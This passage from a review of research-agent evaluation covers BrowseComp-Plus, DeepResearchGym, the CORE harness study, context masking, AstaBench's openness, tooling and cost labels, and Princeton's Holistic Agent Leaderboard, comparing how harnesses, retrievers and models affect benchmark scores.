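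GPT-6.1 Sol also answered 42 of those 80 questions (52.5%) correctly without search. A fixed collection can't rule out answers that a model learned in training. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp, because those two models did so much better than the others without search. Memorised questions probably don't fully explain GPT-6.1 Sol's score. Only 37 of the 80 questions had kept their original wording, so it must have answered at least five revised ones correctly.

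When deep research products work only with their own search engines, BrowseComp-Plus can at most compare the models inside them, and only if the makers sell access to those models separately. The result is little help to a buyer choosing between two finished products.

### A shared search service

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) instead offers researchers a free search service over large, general collections. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million popular web pages from 2022, and the other has more than 180 million pages from a 2024 crawl. An agent sends a query, gets a ranked list from an embedding retriever, and can then fetch the stored text of any page. The rankings stay the same between runs, and researchers can install the whole system on their own computers.

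Researchers can use the service with any questions they like, but nobody has checked that the collection contains the evidence for each one. An agent may therefore fail because the answer isn't in the collection.

Ning and colleagues tested five open systems on 1,000 queries from Bing's search logs, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with the shared service. They took key points from the pages Bing users had clicked and had an LLM judge check how many of these points each answer covered.

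| System | Commercial search | Shared service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Hugging Face's DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The ranking hardly changed, except for two systems that had been tied. That is encouraging, but the systems differ so much that most reasonable tests would rank GPT-Researcher first and Search-R1 last. Scores for individual queries were less stable, especially scores for how well citations supported the claims.

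The comparison also favours the shared service. The queries come with recorded clicks on ClueWeb22 pages, which is why Ning and colleagues searched ClueWeb22-B. Commercial search engines didn't have this advantage, which may be why four of the five systems covered more key points with the shared service. Two commercial systems, from OpenAI and Perplexity, used only their own search. Perplexity's covered 72.5% of the key points, more than any open system, but the test can't show how much of that came from its search engine.

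### Training on stored pages, working on the live web

If skill at searching stored pages did not carry over to the live web, results on a fixed collection would matter much less. The strongest recent evidence that it does carry over comes from training. In December 2026, Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, trained small agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its successes. Some practised with live search and others with a simulated version built from stored documents. (Zijian Chen is the first author of both this paper and BrowseComp-Plus.)

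To build the simulation, the team had an agent write questions from a set of documents. The team then predicted the searches an agent would make for those questions and downloaded the resulting pages once. Before training, the model answered 27.5% of test questions correctly on the live web. It scored 35.4% after training on live search and 38.2% after training in the simulation. Search costs were $4,548 for the live training and $17.52 for the simulated training.

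This shows that an agent can learn search skills on stored pages and use them on the live web. It is only indirect evidence about BrowseComp-Plus, because the simulation used other documents and pages that are good for training aren't necessarily good for testing. Agents' scores on stored pages may not predict which agent would do best on the live web.

*DR Tulu 2* reports that agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. A weaker retriever usually lowers an agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus, but it may be better for training.

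Running the same ten or twenty models in one harness, on both the stored collection and the live web, would directly test whether the rankings match. FutureSearch did this for its own stored pages and found a close match. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues have published only one live-web comparison, GPT-5's score with Google, and comparing rankings requires more than one model.

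## CORE: the same model and documents with different harnesses

In November 2026, a team at Qualcomm used BrowseComp-Plus to compare harnesses instead of models or retrievers. In *CORE*, they kept the model and documents the same and changed the harness. One model answered 66% of the questions correctly with one harness and 80% with another.

The team tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the open general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B, and Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, the model used in Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. Of the three harnesses, the team built CORE itself and adapted the other two, from the open systems Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher, to search stored documents.

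### What the model sees after a search

In all three harnesses, the model can send several queries in one search call and gets up to ten results per query. Each result is a passage of up to 1,024 tokens from a longer document. The harnesses differ in how much of the passage they show and how the model can read more.

| Harness | Shown for each result | Tool for reading more |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | The first 512 tokens of the passage | A second model, GPT-5.1, reads up to 95,000 tokens of the document and returns evidence and a summary |
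| OpenResearcher | An extract of at most 180 characters, chosen to fit the query | The model opens the document 50 lines at a time or searches it for an exact phrase |
| CORE | The best-matching segment, about a tenth of the passage | The model states what it wants to know and gets the best-matching passage and a neighbouring one |

To choose its segments, CORE first retrieves 300 passages with an embedding retriever. It then reranks them with LightOn's Reason-ModernColBERT, the token-by-token retriever from the previous section. The score of a passage is

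Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ),

where hᵢ represents the i-th token of the query and vⱼ the j-th token of the passage. Each query token therefore counts according to its best match anywhere in the passage. CORE keeps ten passages, divides each into about 20 overlapping segments, and applies the same formula to every segment. The token comparisons already exist by then, so this step adds little computation.

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the room that a bestselling author, in the introduction to a book, credited with getting them to start writing it. The other clues are biographical. GPT-5.4's early searches in CORE brought up authors such as Norman Mailer. Once Betty Friedan appeared in the results, the model read more about her and confirmed that she was the eldest of three children and had been a reporter for three years. Another search returned a segment from a history of the New York Public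 Library, where she wrote *The Feminine Mystique*. The model retrieved more of that document and found the answer, the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

None of the three harnesses deletes old search results. If a search returns a segment that CORE has already shown the model, CORE replaces the new copy with a short reference and keeps the first.

### What the team held equal

For each model and benchmark, the three harnesses used the same checkpoint (the exact version of the model), inference settings, questions, documents, passage index, judge and context budget (the limit on how much text the model can hold at once). GPT-5.5 judged the answers, so no model graded its own.

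Besides their tools, the harnesses differ in that only Tongyi's uses a second model to read documents and only CORE has a reranker. A reranker alone made a large difference to GPT-4.1 in the previous section, so CORE's lead may come partly from better retrieval. Another harness could add a reranker without changing anything else.

### Results on three document collections

The table gives the results on BrowseComp-Plus. Peak context is the largest amount of text the model held at any point in a run, reported as the median over all questions.

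| Model | Harness | Correct | Peak context (tokens) | Tokens returned per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi | 84.7% | 93,500 | 26,316 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenResearcher | 91.5% | 35,323 | 3,690 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE | 94.9% | 42,732 | 3,365 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi | 77.7% | 68,318 | 20,757 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenResearcher | 80.7% | 27,126 | 3,022 | 6.0 |
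| Qwen3.8-27B | CORE | 87.1% | 25,188 | 3,701 | 5.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | Tongyi | 65.7% | 80,771 | 15,259 | 5.2 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | OpenResearcher | 79.9% | 41,912 | 1,447 | 20.6 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | CORE | 80.1% | 43,527 | 1,713 | 19.6 |

In the Tongyi harness, GPT-5.4 received about 118,000 tokens of search results per question, from 4.5 searches. In CORE it received about 57,000 tokens from 16.8 searches, so it searched nearly four times as often but received about half as much text. The total amount of text read in the Tongyi harness is higher still, because its peak context doesn't include what GPT-5.1 reads.

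CORE's advantage over OpenResearcher is less consistent. CORE leads by 29 questions with GPT-5.4 and by 53 with Qwen3.8-27B, both differences too large to be chance, but by only two with the Tongyi model. CORE also returned more text per search than OpenResearcher with two of the three models.

The other two benchmarks use larger collections. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 questions and a collection of 6 million Wikipedia articles. The much larger ClimbMix version of BrowseComp-Plus, described in the previous section, has 57 questions in this test. The number of searches per question is in brackets.

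| Benchmark and model | Tongyi | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 | 30.2% (9.1) | 42.7% (30.9) | 51.3% (41.7) |
| Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B | 22.4% (6.4) | 25.9% (13.0) | 34.1% (13.8) |
| Wikipedia, Tongyi model | 17.2% (7.0) | 27.2% (37.4) | 28.4% (35.0) |
| ClimbMix, GPT-5.4 | 50.9% (8.1) | 56.1% (26.8) | 68.4% (27.2) |
| ClimbMix, Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3% (5.4) | 22.8% (14.6) | 35.1% (11.6) |
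| ClimbMix, Tongyi model | 24.6% (6.2) | 31.6% (34.9) | 45.6% (32.2) |

Each search returned about as much text as on BrowseComp-Plus, but the models usually made more searches. On Wikipedia, GPT-5.4's peak context was between 229,000 and 265,000 tokens in every harness.

The Qualcomm team argues that CORE's lead over OpenResearcher grows with the size of the collection. With GPT-5.4, the lead rises from 3.5 points to 8.6 and then 12.3. But GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmarks use different questions, and the 12.3-point lead on ClimbMix amounts to only seven questions.

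To see which parts of CORE matter, the team reran the Tongyi model on BrowseComp-Plus with some of them removed. The model scored 4.6% without tools, 62.6% with embedding search alone, and 70.8% with the reranker and segments added. With the full harness, which also includes the reading tool and shortens repeated segments, it scored 80.1%. The team credits the last 9.3 points to "context management", but it added both features at once, so these scores don't separate their effects. The reading tool is probably the main cause, since it gives the model evidence it would otherwise miss.

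### Does the harness matter as much as the model?

On BrowseComp-Plus, changing the harness moved GPT-5.4's score by 10.2 points, Qwen3.8-27B's by 9.4 and the Tongyi model's by 14.5. Changing the model moved the score by 19.0 points in the Tongyi harness, 11.6 in OpenResearcher and 14.8 in CORE. The table gives the averages for all three benchmarks.

| Average gap, in points | BrowseComp-Plus | Wikipedia | ClimbMix |
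|---|---|---|---|
| Best to worst harness, same model | 11.4 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
| Best to worst model, same harness | 15.1 | 17.5 | 31.0 |

The model mattered more than the harness, but only slightly more on the two larger question sets. These averages depend on which models and harnesses the team tested, and a weaker fourth model or a fourth harness could change them a lot. GPT-5.4 came first in every harness on every benchmark, but Qwen3.8-27B in CORE (87.1%) beat GPT-5.4 in the Tongyi harness (84.7%), so a comparison of those two systems would have ranked the weaker model first.

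Stronger models do not necessarily depend less on their harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that they would, but found otherwise after running five models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. This probably overstates the effect of the harness alone, because it excludes runs hit by a software fault and because the simplest harness had a different web tool from the other two. Counting the excluded runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

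The harness may matter less for long reports. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna four interfaces to the live web. Its scores on DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports, ranged only from 0.527 to 0.534. On DeepWeb-Bench, where the agent has to calculate answers from figures in many sources, they ranged from 26.6 to 31.1. Perhaps a model can write an equally good report from different evidence, or perhaps the report grades are too coarse to show the difference.

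### Why long searches fill the context window

Between turns, a model remembers only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can read at once. The harness therefore sends it the whole history again at every turn. If each search adds k tokens, after n searches the window holds kn tokens and the model has read a total of

k · n(n + 1)/2.

If each search adds 5,000 tokens and nothing is removed, 40 searches put 200,000 tokens in the context window. The model rereads the earlier results after each search, so it reads 4.1 million tokens in total. Keeping old results costs money, can distract the model from the useful evidence, and eventually leaves no room for another search.

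A harness can make room in the model's context window by discarding, masking or summarising. Discarding deletes the oldest messages, including the model's own plans. Masking deletes only the contents of old search results and keeps the model's reasoning and a record of each tool call. Summarising, as in the compaction that Anthropic used for BrowseComp, can preserve findings from anywhere in the run, but it takes extra model output and may omit a detail that matters later.

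### When masking old results helps

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) tested masking with open models of 4 to 284 billion parameters. The harness kept the five most recent tool results and all error messages, and replaced the other results with a placeholder. The model could still reopen any page it had found. The table shows some of the results on BrowseComp-Plus.

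| Retriever | Model | Without masking | With masking | Change | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | gpt-oss-20B | 32.7% | 38.9% | +6.2 | 36 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 45.5% | 48.2% | +2.7 | 40 |
| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 54 |
| AgentIR-4B | gpt-oss-20B | 63.3% | 73.3% | +10.0 | 74 |
| AgentIR-4B | OpenResearcher-30B-A3B | 68.6% | 71.2% | +2.6 | 37 |
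| AgentIR-4B | gpt-oss-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 69 |
| AgentIR-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 58 |
| AgentIR-4B | Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48 |

Zhang and colleagues divide the results into three groups. With a weak retriever, masking helps a little because there is little evidence to find. Masking helps most when a good retriever finds the evidence but a mid-range model struggles to pick it out. Strong models can already ignore the clutter, so masking helps them little and sometimes hides something they need.

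The first two patterns are fairly clear, but the third is not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max and the Tongyi model had almost the same starting score, but the first gained 3.8 points and the second lost 1.1, which is only nine questions. On live-web benchmarks, gpt-oss-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA and gained 8.0 on xBench-DeepSearch. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its lower starting score on xBench, but it started at 72.8% on GAIA and 70.0% on xBench, and those scores are too close to explain a difference of nearly 13 points.

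To explain why masking usually does little harm, the team measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its text when it writes the next word. In three setups, the model's own past reasoning received 54% of the attention and tool results received 26%, although tool results made up most of the text. The latest result received about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. The agents also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a run. A result that receives little attention may still be useful, since a single name in an old page can answer a question.

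Masking also lets a run go on longer, and the extra searches turn some failures into successes. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, masking fixed about three answers for every one it broke. For gpt-oss-120B, it broke about as many answers as it fixed, which explains why 69 extra calls per question brought almost no gain.

Even when every model runs in the same harness, the choice of whether to mask can change the ranking. gpt-oss-20B was 5.3 points behind OpenResearcher-30B-A3B without masking and 2.1 points ahead with it.

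### Is a common harness neutral?

A common harness gives every model the same tools, but some models may have been trained more with similar tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a Qwen model in one harness, which raised its score by 13.5 points in that harness but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it was not trained in. The section on AstaBench describes the opposite mismatch, in which specialised agents lost accuracy with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this puzzle-game benchmark in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own methods for keeping the model's reasoning and compacting its history.

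However, a model does not always do best in its developer's own harness. The Tongyi model did worst in the harness adapted from its developer's. The adaptation changed the search engine, so the model may have lost some of the benefit of its training. The same model scored 80.7% with the same retriever in the masking study's harness, which has tools for searching, opening and finding text much like OpenResearcher's.

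*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results on computer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. When both models ran in the same harness, which one solved more Terminal-Bench 4 tasks depended on the harness. In OpenHands, Claude solved 36 of 63 tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, a simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

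The same rule can affect models very differently. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. Li and colleagues found that this ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI has no default time limit on commands, which suits GPT because GPT usually sets its own.

There is still a good case for a common harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026) rejected product harnesses because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. It ran 14 models in one harness with no model-specific code and measured how often the harness rejected each model's tool calls. The overall rate was 3.3%, and three models from developers other than Anthropic had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a useful check for problems with an unfamiliar tool format, but it cannot show whether the harness's loop, memory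 rules or search result length favour one model.

### Equal tuning instead of identical prompts

Another fair comparison gives every model the same tuning budget instead of the same prompt. Each model's team would get, for example, 50 trial runs on practice questions to adjust the instructions, the length of search results and the memory rules. The evaluator would then freeze the settings and run the real test. This measures what each model can do after a fixed amount of tuning, which is closer to what a company building a product needs to know.

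Studies of prompts for ordinary language models suggest that tuning each harness separately would change some rankings. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) optimised the prompt for each model and found that the order of the models changed significantly. Tuning only one of the systems being compared is worse than tuning none of them. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of embedding models, found that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to distort a leaderboard. The same concern applies to *CORE*, which designed one of its harnesses and adapted the other two.

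An equal budget is not perfectly neutral either, because the evaluator's choice of tuning method could favour one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied six automatic tuning methods to eight models and found that the best method differed from model to model. Tuning also costs money, and it can raise scores without making the system better at research if the practice questions are too similar to the test.

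Evaluators can also run every model in several harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how far their rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and rankings of the underlying models between 0.15 and 0.84. With unlimited questions from one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

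V_M / (V_M + V_MH/k),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MH is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better, and k is the number of harnesses. If V_MH is half of V_M, the limit is 0.67 with one harness, 0.80 with two and 0.89 with four. For the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, even an infinite number of extra questions would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

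## AstaBench: standard tools, cost and openness labels

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released AstaBench in August 2025 to measure how well agents can help with scientific research. AstaBench gives agents a common set of search tools and leaves the rest of the harness to each agent's developers. It also accepts agents that can't use those tools, such as commercial products, and labels them so readers can see which scores came from different conditions.

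*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents from 22 classes. A class is a design, such as ReAct, and the same design with two different models counts as two agents. The suite's 11 benchmarks contain just over 2,400 problems, including 486 that developers can use while building an agent. The benchmarks cover literature understanding, coding, data analysis and whole research projects. An agent's overall score is the average of its scores in those four categories, so the literature benchmarks count for a quarter of it.

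### The literature tests

| Benchmark | Task | Test problems | Papers available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench | List the papers that match a request | 267 | Before June 1, 2025 | Completeness and ranking of the list |
| LitQA2-FullText-Search | Find the biology paper that answers a question | 75 | Before October 17, 2024 | Share of questions with the paper in the top 30 |
| LitQA2-FullText | Answer multiple-choice questions from the same set | 75 | Before October 17, 2024 | Share correct |
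| ScholarQA-CS2 | Write a cited report on a computer science question | 100 | Before May 1, 2025 | Average of four grades from an LLM judge |
| ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | Build a table comparing a given set of papers | 100 | Only the given papers | Share of the reference table's statements that the agent's table supports |

A PaperFindingBench request may refer loosely to one paper ("the alpha-geometry paper"), set conditions such as a conference and a cited work, or describe a topic. For a topic, nobody knows every relevant paper, so Bragg and colleagues estimate the recall R. They combine it with N, a measure of how near the top the relevant papers are, as

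2RN/(R + N).

An agent that ranks its results very well (N = 0.9) but finds only 30% of the papers scores 0.45, below the simple average of 0.6.

One question in ScholarQA-CS2 is how researchers usually evaluate diversity in recommendation systems. The judge grades the answer on coverage and precision and grades its citations on the same two measures, so citations make up half the score.

### Search with a date cutoff

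The standard tools search Ai2's large collection of scientific papers, the Asta Scientific Corpus. An agent can use them to search for passages or papers, look up a title or an author, and find papers that cite a given paper. Ai2 offers the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, so developers can add them to most harnesses.

The search tools leave out papers dated on or after each benchmark's cutoff date. If a developer tests a new agent on the diversity question in December 2026, and a survey from March 2026 answers it in full, the tools won't return that survey, because the cutoff for ScholarQA-CS2 is May 1, 2025. The new agent works from much the same literature as the agents of 2025. Without a cutoff, the correct answers to some requests would also change, since a list of papers that cite a famous work grows every month.

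A cutoff date is useful only if the evidence predates it, so Bragg and colleagues kept only 85 of the 199 questions in the original LitQA2, those whose source paper was in the search index and met the cutoff.

The date cutoff is a looser control than BrowseComp-Plus's fixed corpus. It limits which papers can appear, but Ai2's search engine ranks them, and results could shift if Ai2 improved the engine or added older papers. Neither control can rule out answers that a model learned in training.

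### Openness and tooling labels

The openness label describes how much of an agent outsiders can inspect and run.

| Openness | Example | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Open code, open model | OpenSciLM, with a model based on Llama 3.1 | The whole system |
| Open code, closed model | ReAct with GPT-5 | The method, while OpenAI still offers the model |
| Closed, with an API (an interface for other software) | OpenAI Deep Research | The questions, sent to the current product |
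| Closed, with only a user interface | Elicit, a literature research product | The questions, typed in by hand |

The tooling label describes what the agent used during the test.

| Tooling | Example | Tools used |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ReAct | Only those supplied with the task |
| Custom interface | Asta Scholar QA, Ai2's report-writing agent | The agent's own tools, over Ai2's papers and with the same cutoff |
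| Fully custom | Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Anything else, including the live web |

An agent can be open and still use its own search. STORM, a research system with public code, is labeled fully custom for tooling. The openness label also depends on the model, so ReAct is labeled fully open with Meta's Llama-4-Scout but only partly open with GPT-5.

The labels let AstaBench list closed products without treating the test conditions as equal. On ScholarQA-CS2, ReAct with GPT-5 scored 79.8% and OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4%. ReAct searched Ai2's collection of papers up to the cutoff date, while OpenAI's product used its own search. This difference in access could have helped either system, so the close scores don't show that the two are equally good at searching or reasoning.

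The labels don't show how much the conditions affected the scores, and "custom interface" may sound like a smaller difference than it is. In the Qualcomm team's experiments with CORE, changing how GPT-5.4 received the same documents changed its score by 10 points.

### Cost from logged usage and frozen prices

Bragg and colleagues report cost because developers can raise an agent's accuracy just by spending more. Suppose an agent gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right. If its errors are independent, running it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to

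3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648,

or about 65%, for three times the money.

AstaBench runs on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute that logs the tokens used in every model call. Ai2 multiplies those counts by prices from a saved copy of a public price list. The cost of a run is

Σ (p₁u + p₂c + p₃o),

added up over all model calls. Here u is the number of new input tokens, c is the number of input tokens that the provider has cached and charges less for, o is the number of output tokens, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prices.

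For example, at invented prices of $1, $0.10 and $10 per million tokens, a run with 40,000 new input tokens, 60,000 cached ones and 5,000 output tokens would cost $0.04 + $0.006 + $0.05, or 9.6 cents. If the provider halves its prices next year, the leaderboard will still list an identical run at 9.6 cents, so a later agent can't look more efficient just because prices fell. Whenever Ai2 updates the price list, it recalculates every entry.

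Buyers have to recalculate the cost using current prices and any discount for slower batch processing, which Ai2 ignores. The literature products Elicit and SciSpace have no cost figure.

### Two agents on the score-cost frontier

An agent is on the score-cost frontier if no other agent matches or beats its score for less money. The table shows some of the agents that attempted all 11 benchmarks. Smolagents Coder is a general agent that acts by writing code. Asta v0 is Ai2's own agent. It passes each problem to one of five specialised agents, which together use five models, according to Ai2's launch post, *AstaBench* (2025).

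| Agent | Overall score | Cost per problem | Literature score | Literature cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-5-mini | 31.6% | $0.04 | 36.5% | $0.05 |
| Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 | 37.5% | $0.13 | 46.0% | $0.12 |
| ReAct, o3 | 39.4% | $0.16 | 46.8% | $0.35 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | $0.40 | 45.4% | $0.36 |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 44.0% | $0.31 | 54.6% | $0.30 |
| Asta v0 | 53.0% | $3.40 | 62.2% | $0.58 |

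ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4 is not on the overall frontier, because ReAct with GPT-5 scores higher and costs less. GPT-5-mini and Asta v0 are both on it, though Asta v0 scores 21 points higher and costs 85 times as much. A thousand problems would cost about $40 with GPT-5-mini and $3,400 with Asta v0.

Which agent is the best value depends on how much a solved problem is worth. Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 in ReAct raises the score by 12.4 points and costs $0.27 more. Switching from there to Asta v0 adds another 9.0 points for $3.09 more. If we treat scores as success rates and compare only these three agents, GPT-5-mini is the best choice when a solved problem is worth less than about $2, and Asta v0 is worth its price only when a solved problem is worth more than about $34.

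The overall columns are a poor guide for choosing a research assistant to read papers, though. Whole research projects account for almost all of Asta v0's extra cost and about eight points of its nine-point lead. In that category, Asta v0 scored 68.8% at $12.57 per problem, while ReAct with GPT-5 scored 36.1% at $0.49. Averaged over the other three categories, Asta v0 leads by only one point, because it does better on literature but worse on coding.

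An agent's scores can also vary widely across the benchmarks in the literature average. ReAct with GPT-5-mini got 74.7% on the LitQA2 multiple-choice questions but only 26.7% on ScholarQA-CS2, so it would be a poor choice for writing reports. Asta Scholar QA with GPT-4o-mini was even cheaper, at about one cent per report, and scored 78.5% on ScholarQA-CS2.

A model with a low price per token can still cost more per problem. With the ReAct agent, Llama-4-Scout cost $0.68 per problem and scored 7.9%, while o3 cost $0.16 and scored 39.4%. Bragg and colleagues found that weaker models often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

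### Did GPT-5 make specialised agents worse?

Bragg and colleagues report that most of their specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with older models, although GPT-5 was the best model for ReAct overall. The table gives scores with 95% ranges.

| Agent | Test | With GPT-5 | With an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | ScholarQA-CS2 | 85.9 ± 1.6 | 87.7 ± 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
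| Asta DataVoyager | Data analysis | 29.6 ± 4.9 | 31.1 ± 5.0 (o3) |
| Asta Code | Running research code | 13.5 ± 9.4 | 16.3 ± 9.4 (GPT-4.1) |

All three drops are small enough to be chance, and Ai2's agent for building literature tables did best with GPT-5. The results are better evidence that a newer model helped these agents little than that it harmed them. This matters to developers, who might expect an upgrade to help automatically.

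Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, which would be another case of a harness suiting one model. The results from general agents are mixed. On the research code test, GPT-5 scored 41.1% in ReAct and 3.6% in Smolagents Coder. On the easier of the two research project tests, it scored 30.0% in ReAct and 62.8% in Smolagents Coder. Both gaps are far too large to be chance, but they favour different agents, so a general advantage in ReAct can't explain them both. Ai2 may also have written its specialised agents' instructions to suit the older models, but nobody has tested this.

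### Commercial products against a simple agent

None of the closed products could attempt the whole suite, but seven wrote reports for ScholarQA-CS2.

| System | Score | Cost per report | Tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with tables, o3 | 88.7% | $2.93 | Custom interface |
| Asta Scholar QA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | $0.13 | Custom interface |
| Elicit | 85.5% | Not available | Fully custom |
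| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6% | Not available | Fully custom |
| FutureHouse Crow | 81.1% | $0.11 | Fully custom |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 79.8% | $0.37 | Standard |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4% | $1.80 | Fully custom |
| FutureHouse Falcon | 77.6% | $0.40 | Fully custom |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3% | $0.42 | Fully custom |
| You.com Research API | 55.0% | Not available | Fully custom |

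Only Elicit and SciSpace clearly beat ReAct with GPT-5, by about five points. Crow's 1.3-point lead is within the noise. Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace to their citation grades, so readers who care mostly about a report's content might notice less difference.

ReAct used Ai2's search tools, which cover little besides scientific papers, and a good index of papers is a large part of what a literature product provides. ReAct's results therefore don't show that the companies' software adds almost nothing. Measuring the value of the index would require running ReAct on the same questions with an ordinary web search.

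### Ai2's agents on Ai2's tests

Ai2's agents lead on most of the literature benchmarks, and Ai2 chose the questions. PaperFindingBench is a subset of the tests that Ai2 uses to develop its search agent, Asta Paper Finder. Many of the requests are ones that Paper Finder had trouble with, which should lower its score. But among the topic requests it could handle, Ai2 favoured those where removing one of Paper Finder's components made the results worse, which gives an advantage to agents with a similar design.

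Ai2 also knew how it would score the answers. In the launch results, Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as ReAct, the next-best agent. In October 2025, Ai2 revised the task instructions to reflect the scoring more fairly. General agents improved and their costs roughly doubled, while Paper Finder's results stayed the same because it had never used that part of the instructions. In the paper, Paper Finder leads by 39.7% to 26.4%, a score about 1.5 times as high. Much of the original gap therefore came from instructions that gave outside agents too little information.

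The closed products had a different advantage because Ai2 could not apply the date cutoff to their searches. This probably mattered little for ScholarQA-CS2 in 2025, when the cutoff was only a few months old, but a product tested today could search an extra year and a half of papers.

Ai2 stored the closed products' answers, so other researchers can grade them again, for example with a different LLM judge. But they can't use the stored answers to test new questions or check whether a product would still write the same report. Ai2's own research assistant, Asta, has also changed. In October 2026, *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026) announced the public release of a model that now writes Asta's reports.

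The models in these tables are old, and Ai2 added newer ones, including GPT-5.5, to the leaderboard in April 2026. The paper's finding that open models lag far behind is especially dated. The best fully open agent, which scored 11.1% overall, used Llama-4-Scout, and open models have improved greatly since.

### Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from Princeton University, also reports cost next to accuracy. It lists the cost of running a whole benchmark, while AstaBench lists the average cost per problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover web tasks, coding, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

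The table shows the top three entries for HAL's web benchmarks, from Princeton University's *HAL*.

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74.5%, $178 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high effort: 70.9%, $180 | Claude Opus 4.1, high effort: 68.5%, $562 |
| AssistantBench | o3: 38.8%, $15 | GPT-5: 35.2%, $42 | o4-mini, low effort: 28.1%, $9 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0%, $1,577 | Claude Sonnet 4, high effort: 39.3%, $1,610 |

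The second entry on Online Mind2Web cost nine times as much as the first and scored lower. The two ran in different harnesses, so the cost difference isn't due to the models alone. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower at higher reasoning effort in the same harness, and Kapoor and colleagues found other cases where more effort reduced accuracy.

HAL standardises how tests run and what the software logs, but Bragg and colleagues point out that it doesn't supply a common search tool. Two HAL agents may therefore have different access to information, as on BrowseComp. AstaBench offers better control for comparing literature agents, while HAL covers more kinds of tasks outside science.

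Both suites include CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published analyses and is unrelated to the CORE harness. Ai2's version omits tasks that need a graphics processor, and its best agent in the paper, ReAct with o3, scored 56.8%. At Princeton, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness based on Claude Code than in Princeton's earlier one, scoring 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. Princeton declared the benchmark solved. The team has since stopped adding new models to HAL and is measuring agents' reliability instead.

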